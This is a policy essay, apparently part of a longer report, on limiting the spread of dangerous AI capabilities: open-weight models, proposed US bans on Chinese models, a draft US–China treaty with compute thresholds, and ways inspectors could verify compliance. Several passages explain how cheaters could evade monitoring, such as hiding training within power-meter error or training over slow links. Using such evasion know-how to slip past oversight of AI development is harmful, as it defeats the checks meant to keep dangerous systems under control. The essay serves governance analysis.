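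Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks people overstate the defensive benefit of open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes his view that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this, because Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of chips, but it shows that a closed model can fail a legitimate defender who urgently needs it. Developers of closed models could partly fix this problem by approving security teams in advance, which would weaken the case for publishing the most dangerous models.

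### What a US ban on Chinese models could stop

After K3's release, American officials discussed several ways to restrict Chinese models. Just Security lists a ban on using them in government systems, an emergency declaration to limit commercial transactions, disclosure requirements, and warnings from financial regulators and intelligence agencies. Officials even raised using export controls against imports. In a letter, 179 AI companies opposed restrictions, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later signed it too. Anthropic didn't sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

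A ban on official use would be the easiest to enforce, because the government controls its own computers. It could reduce the risk that a foreign model with hidden flaws or political slants is used in sensitive work. Congress or the president might also bar American companies from hosting Chinese models on their cloud services or selling products built on them. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

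Even there, officials would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. A ban might cover DoorDash's use, but it might be unclear whether it also covered Composer 2. A model trained on Kimi's replies would be even harder to classify, and its buyer might not know where the replies came from.

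The emergency powers law exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok, and a company might argue that the exemption covers freely published weights too. A ban on sharing weights would also face free-speech objections that American courts have yet to settle.

None of these measures would remove private copies. Hugging Face could take down Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but people who had already downloaded the weights could share them, and servers outside the United States could keep offering them. A criminal willing to hack a hospital won't delete a model because using it has become illegal. The ban would mostly take the model away from American businesses and security teams that obey the law, so it is a poor way to stop hackers. It makes more sense as a way to limit dependence on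 Chinese suppliers or protect American developers from cheap competition.

Just Security proposes instead making access to the US market depend on safety tests, with the same tests for American and Chinese models. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. If they come after publication, this proposal has the same weakness, because failing a model does nothing about the copies already in circulation. But a Chinese developer that wants American customers would have a reason to submit its model for testing before publishing it, or to filter it more thoroughly than Moonshot did. The strength of that incentive depends on the developer's interest in the US market, and a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue there to lose.

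## International agreements and how they could be checked

American export law could not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, and Chinese law could not have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo. A treaty between the two governments could cover both companies. But each government would hold back its own developers only if it could check that the other was doing the same, and finding out what a computer has been used for is harder than counting missiles.

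Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, wrote out such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Their aim goes far beyond keeping hacking tools away from criminals, but a treaty with a narrower aim would need many of the same checks.

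### The draft treaty

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. A technical body would keep records and organise inspections. The rules on training would depend on how much compute a developer uses.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer shows its code and data, uses only approved methods and waits for American and Chinese inspectors to agree |
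| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The treaty's compute limit is low enough that it would forbid the training run for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek finished in 2024 using about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

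Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it in a declared, monitored site. The owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them.

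Members would also forbid research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train one model across scattered sites. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such research, so in the United States it would face the free-speech objections that Mark and Scher examined. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. All members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters as part of leaving.

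### Sixteen chips for a year

Anyone could keep 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the cluster could perform:

$$16\times(1.98\times10^{15})\times0.5\times(3.15\times10^{7})\approx5\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP a year}$$

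That is half the banned amount, so an undeclared cluster would need two years to complete a banned run, but it would pass the monitoring level of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, the yearly total falls to about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The limit on further training looks easier to break, because the same cluster would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days. As a partial safeguard, the draft also caps the memory of an undeclared cluster at 1.28 terabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Kimi K3, at about 1.56 terabytes, would not fit in that memory, but many smaller open-weight models would.

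Better algorithms would steadily increase what those 16 chips can do. Without the research ban, the treaty's limits on chips would slowly stop working, even at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume.

Governments could set the chip limit below 16 H100s, but they would struggle to enforce even that limit. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home, so officials would have to rely on sales records and informants to find them.

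### What inspectors could look at

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four claims that a state would have to prove. The state must show that it trained and ran its declared models as it described, that those models passed whatever tests the agreement requires, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest to fake, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can hide another site.

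They propose six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer could test all four claims by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 hardware-related methods are to use. The table combines the two accounts and adds what each kind of evidence might reveal to a rival.

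| Evidence | State of readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records and a register of chips | Trade records exist; a register would take some work | Purchases and customers |
| Location checks on chips | Software versions are close to ready | Positions of sensitive sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready | Layout and equipment of a site |
| Power and heat readings | Ready for finding large sites, but not for telling AI from other computing | Size and working hours of a site |
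| Programs that recognise training from usage patterns | Work in cooperative data centres | Customers' habits |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Not yet ready | Possibly weights, data and code |
| Logs made inside the chip | Basic security features exist; the rest needs research | The same, if someone breaks the security |
| Repeating part of a training run | Needs research | Weights, data and code |
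| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Whatever the staff know |
| Spying | In use | The target's secrets and the spy's methods |

The methods that reveal least about a company's activities are mostly the ones that work today. Power meter readings would give a rival almost no information about how a company trains its models, but they cannot distinguish language-model computing from weather forecasting. Programs that recognise AI training have reached 95% accuracy, but according to Ansari nobody has systematically tested them against users trying to disguise it.

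Repeating part of a training run is the best way to check a developer's account of what it did. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the next one. If a developer faked a share f of the intervals and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is:

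$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

If a developer faked 5% of the intervals, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. The two governments could run the checks on a small cluster that both guard, so that neither takes the weights. Researchers still have to work out how to spot data and code designed to fool the test.

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the declared work took place. To learn whether the chips also did something else, inspectors would compare the declared work with the total that power readings imply. If a site has 100,000 H100s and the readings are accurate to within 2%, the owner could hide the work of 2,000 chips, which is enough for a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days.

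A cruder method that avoids some of this uncertainty is for inspectors to require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. But Ansari cites work showing that developers can train large models with a hundredth of the usual connection speed, which is one reason the draft treaty would ban research into training methods that work at such low speeds.

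The best hardware methods are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure monitoring inside chips, and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and informants, unless engineers can add the monitoring equipment to existing chips. The draft treaty would have inspectors switch off a site's chips if they could not be sure what the chips were being used for.

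Baker and colleagues also restrict their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, so the treaty has no tested way to find violations that involve between 16 and a few thousand chips.

### Checking on researchers

Research is even easier to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that developers used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop around half of the new methods behind two leading models, and it identifies no way to detect every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test which ideas work at scale.

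The researchers are also few enough to track and interview, as Barnett suggested. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. Governments could also place auditors in the laboratories most likely to break the rules and pay informants, who get 10 to 30% of the money collected under the US financial regulator's scheme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that a ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though it calls the figure speculative. It also expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Tracking and interviewing people would then reveal less, because copies of an AI system can work anywhere with enough chips.

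### Why use is harder to control than training

Barnett argues that governments should prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because restricting its use afterwards is far harder. A finished model runs on a few chips, so the 100,000 chips that trained it could be split into 6,250 separate clusters of 16, each able to run a copy. Governments would then have to find all of those clusters and either check them for forbidden work or make sure they ran only approved models.

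The developer might offer to delete the model instead, but it could not prove that it had, because inspectors who watch someone erase a drive can't know whether anyone copied it earlier. Barnett adds that even if tamper-proof logs recorded the whole run, someone could recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off while it works. The developer would be in the best position to do this because it has the machines. With plutonium, inspectors can at least compare the amount a reactor should have produced with the measured amount. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a similar check would not reveal the copy.

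After a developer trains a dangerous model, Barnett would have governments monitor the developer's computers for signs that the weights had been copied outside the facility. This monitoring might start too late to catch the first copy. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, though they could not verify that they had succeeded.

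This limits what any treaty could do about capabilities that have already spread. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using published models, and their treaty would restrict only large amounts of further training. It could prevent a stronger successor to K3.1 Pro, but everyone who had downloaded K3.1 Pro would still have it and its ability to break into networks.

### Lessons from other weapons

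Supporters of an AI treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors measure the controlled thing? | Yes, they weigh uranium and plutonium | Partly, because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses | They can count chips, but not easily see what the chips do |
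| Does cheating give a quick advantage? | Yes, if the state already has material close to weapons grade | Rarely a decisive one | Possibly within weeks |
| Where may inspectors go? | Declared sites, and some others under an extra agreement | Declared sites, and in principle any site at short notice | Declared sites at all times, and others if the council agrees |

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because a bomb needs a known amount of a rare material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure. No such figure exists for AI, and a limit on computation, measured in FLOP, would need regular revision.

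A government that cheated could also benefit sooner with AI. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 12 days, on the same assumptions as before. The draft treaty gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so diplomats might just finish before the run did. Sanctions would take much longer to hurt. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, since a cheat might then need a decade or more to build new ones. They rejected the idea because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

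On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention seems to give inspectors more access than the draft AI treaty does. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft AI treaty, an inspection of an undeclared site needs the consent of the whole council, so China or the United States could block a visit to a suspicious site in its own territory. However, no country has demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and invites a demand in return.

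States can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for it. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year.

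This case is a reason to doubt that staff would reveal a secret AI project. The effort employed as many people as live in a small city, yet it stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. That counts against the view of Scher and colleagues, who think a determined intelligence service would probably notice any large effort. It also had a civilian purpose as cover, as almost any data centre would.

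The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan is a closer parallel to stolen weights. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, partly through a factory in Malaysia. Investigators found warhead designs on computers belonging to network members in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files but could not show that no other copies existed.

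Good inspection does not guarantee that anyone will stop a violation either. In the early 1990s, intelligence from member states led the IAEA to demand a special inspection of suspected plutonium production in North Korea. The government refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but no other government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping North Korea.

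### Distrust, military sites and concentrated power

The United States and China trust each other very little, so critics can reasonably ask why either would let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Barnett points to the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep hostility. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads and did not need to know how the weapons worked. An AI inspector might have to examine training code, which a competitor would like to steal. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk with equipment that reports only whether a site followed the rules. Both governments would then have to trust the equipment, even though one of the two countries probably made its chips.

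Military sites are the hardest case. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have data centres well above the 16-chip limit, and they will not want foreigners inside. The draft treaty would let such sites use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer inspectors, which would make them the natural place for a state to cheat. Barnett suggests satellite images, power lines and purchase records as further evidence. These could show that a base had no room for 100,000 chips, but hardly that it had no room for 1,000.

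A country could also refuse access and claim to be protecting unrelated secrets. In nuclear inspections, other states may treat refusal as a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. That might deter a small country, but if the United States or China refused, other members would have to decide whether to punish one of the two governments running the treaty.

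The other major worry is that a treaty strong enough to work would give too much power to the people who run it. Officials would know where the chips are, what people run on them and where the leading researchers work. Some proposals would also let governments disable chips remotely. Ansari expects many importing countries to reject this because it would give a few chip-producing states control over their infrastructure. Under the draft treaty, two governments could change the rules for everyone else, and a country that never joined could still face an attack on its data centres.

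Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might end up with unrivalled power. This argument is strong only for readers who think superintelligence is both possible and near. It is a much weaker reason for tracking researchers to delay better hacking tools by a year. Some safeguards would help in either case. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large computing sites and require several parties to approve any action that disables chips. The size limit would protect ordinary users, but it would also leave small clusters unmonitored, and those are enough to run a dangerous model.

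### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises. The White House called its side of the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name did not commit either government to discussing the superintelligence that worries Scher and colleagues. The Chinese announcement,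 in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term AI.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted limits. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global regulation and Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless reports an agreement on basic safeguards. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect on November 19.

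Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, saying that Trump and Xi both wanted people involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an observer who sees an officer press a button can't tell whether the officer made the decision or just accepted the computer's recommendation.

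These steps resemble the first stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. That path begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then moves on to confidential reports about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Inspections and limits come later. An incident channel could be useful even without inspections or limits. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, American officials could quickly ask Beijing for help, and Beijing could explain that it was not behind the attack.

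A narrower agreement might do more against proliferation than anything the leaders have announced. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could already work with China on shared standards for open weights and for testing whether models help with biological weapons. Each government could then promise to stop its developers from publishing any model that failed the tests. Neither government would need inspectors to notice a breach, since anyone can see a published model, but people would already have copies by then. The tests would therefore have to come before publication, and each government would need to trust the other's results or confirm them without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think engineers can build the equipment for this, but much of it does not exist yet.

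## Do centralised states restrict proliferation more easily than liberal democracies?

A centralised state can usually issue an order faster than a liberal democracy, and fewer people can challenge the order. But the order's success in keeping a capability from spreading also depends on what officials know and on what foreigners outside their control do. The table compares the United States, China, the European Union and a typical host country with weak enforcement, meaning one that has data centres or busy ports but few trained inspectors.

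| | United States | China | European Union | Host with weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of action** | Hours under existing powers, years for a new law | Days to months | Months to years | Months to pass a law, years to train people to apply it |
| **Legal checks** | Congress and constitutional rights, but limited court review of export decisions | Few, because courts answer to the Communist Party | Strong, because national and EU courts can strike down rules | Vary widely |
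| **Information about firms** | Company filings, tips and foreign partners | Registration and party organisations inside firms | Uneven across member states | Poor |
| **Leverage over supply** | AI chips and leading closed models | Rare earths and leading open-weight models | Dutch chipmaking machines | Little beyond land and electricity |
| **Cost to civil liberties** | Low for chip licences, high for watching users | High, because the same tools serve censorship | Low so far, because courts restrict mass surveillance | Depends on who gets the data |
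| **Credibility abroad** | Alliances help, sudden policy changes hurt | Secrecy and retaliation hurt | Fairly predictable, but member states issue the licences | Low if it cannot enforce what it promises |

The type of government explains only some of these differences. The United States and the EU's members are all democracies, but the US government can cut off access to most of the world's best AI chips and the EU cannot, because Nvidia is American. If Nvidia were Chinese, China's government would have much of that leverage. The EU's structure also matters, because coordination between EU institutions and national authorities can make enforcement inconsistent, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025).

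### Ordering and watching

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for intensive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with materials anyone can buy. The government can't remove the materials from circulation, and threats of punishment won't stop the few people who want mass destruction whatever happens to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. The state would then need "preventive policing", watching everyone closely enough to catch such a person while they are preparing.

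Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer reviews the recording and decides whether to intervene. If this cost about $140 per person per year, Bostrom estimates, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output. Bostrom makes no overall judgement on whether such a system should be built, but warns that it could protect despots from rebellion.

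A centralised state could introduce total surveillance with less resistance, but the system would have to be extremely reliable. China has about 1.4 billion people, so if one in a million tried to misuse a dangerous capability, there would be 1,400 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, they would miss 14. That might be tolerable if each could break into a company's network, but not if each could destroy a city. Bostrom's argument therefore supports total surveillance only for capabilities far more destructive than the hacking tools now in circulation.

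China's internet censorship, probably the largest real attempt to control what people can reach online, is far less reliable than that. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) describes it as a tax on information. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, mostly works by making banned material slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach. In a 2015 survey of city residents, only 5% had ever got around it. The rest mostly said they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. In 2014, about 0.2% of internet users in mainland China posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where the site was not blocked.

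Friction, such as removing the weights from popular websites, would probably deter many casual users of a dangerous AI model as well. But a censor can be satisfied when 95% of people don't bother, whereas the few who do bother to find a hacking tool are likely to include the most dangerous users. Friction also fails when people badly want what is behind it, as a ransomware gang that expects to earn millions always does. Downloads of software for evading the firewall jumped after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

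Chinese censors use fear against journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Roberts explains in *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that threats against the whole online population would be hard to make credible. This suggests that China has the most power over AI where few people are involved, because it can frighten the handful of companies able to publish a leading model much more easily than the millions of people who might download one.

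Officials also have to find out what those companies are doing. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Chinese law requires private companies to maintain an internal Communist Party organisation, which gives the state a direct view of their work. American regulators have no equivalent. Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that Chinese regulators are also gaining experience because they can reuse tools such as the algorithm registry for each new set of rules. But Roberts says in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that too much repression can reduce what a government knows about its population. An engineer who fears punishment for bringing bad news may not report a leak.

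Scholars of "fragmented authoritarianism" argue that Chinese ministries and local governments bargain, compete and follow their own interests when they carry out central policy. Bartley (2025), in *China’s AI Development Trajectory*, gives chipmaking as an example. Beijing wanted the country to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025, but the estimated figure for 2024 was 30%, and local governments had put the economic potential of AI ahead of Beijing's security aims. Beijing has tightened its control of strategic technologies since 2022, so this description is partly out of date. But Xi was still complaining about local officials' "reckless investment" in July 2025, and *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports that the mandates of China's internet, industry and market regulators still overlap.

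China's central government may not want strict enforcement anyway. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, as Zhang (2024) points out in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang thinks these roles, together with American chip controls, give it little reason to regulate AI strictly. It has acted quickly mainly where it feared losing control of public discussion, which is a different danger from a model that writes exploits.

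### China's own smuggling problem

China's mineral controls are the closest comparison to American chip controls, because in both cases a government tries to keep physical goods from a rival. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of antimony, gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico over the next five months, although neither country mines much antimony and each has only one smelter. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025) reports that American imports of the three minerals were on course to match or exceed their level before the ban.

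The methods resembled those of chip smugglers. The head of one American company said that he got about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China through another Asian country, in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500, but larger shipments risked attracting attention. The ban raised prices to record levels and limited how much individual buyers could get, but it did not cut off the supply. American controls have had a similar effect on chips. Mislabelled gallium may be harder to spot than a rack of servers, but China had an advantage over BIS because the goods started on its own territory.

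Beijing responded with tools similar to Washington's. Lu, in *China Steps Up Enforcement of Critical Mineral Export Controls*, counts at least 11 companies penalised in one year, including one that paid about $134,000 for exporting a rare earth without a licence. Serious smugglers can go to prison for more than five years. Since July 2026 the Commerce Ministry has also offered possible rewards for tips and lighter penalties for companies that report themselves, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). The rewards suggest that the ministry cannot see every shipment itself.

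### Whom a measure has to watch

A chip licence mostly affects companies, whereas a rule against running a particular model could require the government to inspect anybody's computer. People who say civil liberties make restriction infeasible in a democracy often fail to distinguish between such measures.

| Measure | Who bears it | Main limit in the United States | Main limit in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
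| Licensing chip exports | A few chipmakers and their customers | The export statute | EU and national export law |
| Checking large cloud customers | Cloud companies and big users | Companies can contest demands for their records | Data protection law, where the records concern individuals |
| Government access to prompts | Everyone who uses the service | Usually a warrant to read a person's messages | Strict limits on indiscriminate surveillance |
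| Searching private computers | Anyone who owns one | A warrant based on specific evidence | Authorisation for a specific case |

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it gives business records limited protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their bank kept about them. Congress could probably require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must already do. But inspectors could not demand the records on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. Such a review delays an investigation by days, but customer checks would still be feasible.

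Prompts are much more private than a list of companies renting chips, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles. A developer can screen prompts on its own service without violating the Fourth Amendment, which restricts only the government and those acting for it. If Congress ordered every developer to scan all prompts and report suspicious ones to the police, courts might treat the developers as government agents. Police would probably need a warrant to obtain prompts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for a week of phone location records even though a phone company held them, and an appeals court had already required one for stored emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In an emergency, however, federal law lets communications companies volunteer information that could prevent death or serious injury, so a developer that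 saw someone preparing a biological attack could report them without waiting for a warrant.

European courts have been stricter about mass collection. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for at least six months. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed this only while a country faces a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time and under independent review. A government could perhaps use that exception after an AI-assisted attack, but not to monitor permanently for future attacks.

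Searching private computers would meet the most resistance. A government trying to remove K3.1 Pro from circulation wouldn't know who had it, and an American warrant requires specific evidence and must describe the place to be searched. Chinese officials would face far weaker limits. China's 2021 privacy law gives people rights against companies, but its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services.

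Democracies can therefore restrict chips and large training runs without giving up much privacy, but they would struggle to control a model once it is on private machines, so it is more important for them to act early. Barnett also expects early action to be easier politically, because voters will later depend on AI and AI companies will have more money to lobby against restrictions. He cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

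### Agreement at home and abroad

Centralised government makes some domestic decisions faster. China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had them in force by August. The EU's AI Act, a much broader law, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But a democracy can also move quickly when an agency already has the power to act, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

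Regulating quickly can harm the industry being regulated. Zhang describes how China's crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022 moved much faster than American or European regulators could, and frightened investors away from the industry. Officials in a one-party state also still have to coordinate. Wong's *China targets smugglers to strengthen export controls on critical minerals* describes a meeting in Shenzhen where the Commerce Ministry, the police ministry, customs officials and the highest court, among others, discussed how to enforce the mineral controls.

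Agreement between governments is a separate problem, which central rule does little to solve. Suppose a control works only if three governments adopt it, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all three adopt it is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. If one is a centralised state that is certain to adopt it, the chance rises only to 64%, because the other two can still refuse.

Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) calls enforcement one of the greatest challenges for such controls, because it requires coordination between countries with different laws and unequal capacity. China could not order Thai or Mexican customs officers to stop antimony, any more than BIS can order Malaysian officers to search a data centre. The United States has at least persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines. China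 has no comparable allies that control important parts of the AI supply chain, though its near-monopoly on refined rare earths lets it pressure governments that disagree with it.

Bostrom accepts that a state with perfect control over its own population can still race against its rivals. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He therefore treats effective global governance as a separate requirement from domestic policing.

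### Whose promises hold

There is not yet a body of evidence on which governments keep AI agreements, so nuclear weapons are the best available comparison. Many studies have found that democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to seek them. One study cited in *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) found that democracies were more likely to, perhaps because the weapons are popular with voters in countries such as India and France.

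Way and Weeks think the earlier studies compared the wrong groups. They separate personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state and neither the party nor the army can restrain him. Such a leader has more to gain from a nuclear bomb, which deters foreign intervention without creating a strong army that might overthrow him. He also needs fewer people's consent to pay for it.

They examined countries year by year from 1946 to 2009, using two separate lists of nuclear programmes.

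| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | Personalist dictatorships | All other governments |
|---|---|---|
| First list of programmes | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Second list of programmes | 7.0% | 2.1% |

The difference remained after controlling for factors such as the number of neighbouring countries, military resources and wealth. The published version, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), reaches the same conclusion. But few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb, so the result depends heavily on a handful of leaders.

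By the study's measure, China was personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, although it was a one-party state throughout. If the pattern carries over to AI, the reliability of a promise from Beijing may depend less on whether China holds elections than on whether anyone around Xi can stop him from breaking it. This is a stretch, because the study measured who pursued weapons, not who kept agreements or stopped exports.

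Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) argue that democracies seeking nuclear weapons are more likely than other governments to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than join and cheat, because their leaders face tighter constraints at home. They tested this argument on countries with active weapons programmes. Some well-known cases fit: India and Israel never joined, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and pursued weapons anyway. But Pakistan also stayed out, including under military rule.

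If this is right, democracies have a better record of complying with treaties partly because of which ones sign. A democracy that intended to build a forbidden AI system might refuse to join. That would at least warn other governments, which is better than their discovering a secret programme years later.

Democracies also generally honour alliance commitments more often than autocracies do, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. But IGCC adds that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are the most sceptical that their allies would defend them, so a good average record does not reassure every ally.

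Other governments have reason to doubt that American AI policy will last. Within about a year, the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, banned sales of the H20 chip to China and then allowed them again, and offered China the much better H200. A Dutch minister deciding whether to give up ASML sales has to wonder whether the next president will reverse the policy or trade it for something else. A treaty approved by the Senate would be a firmer commitment than an executive order, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

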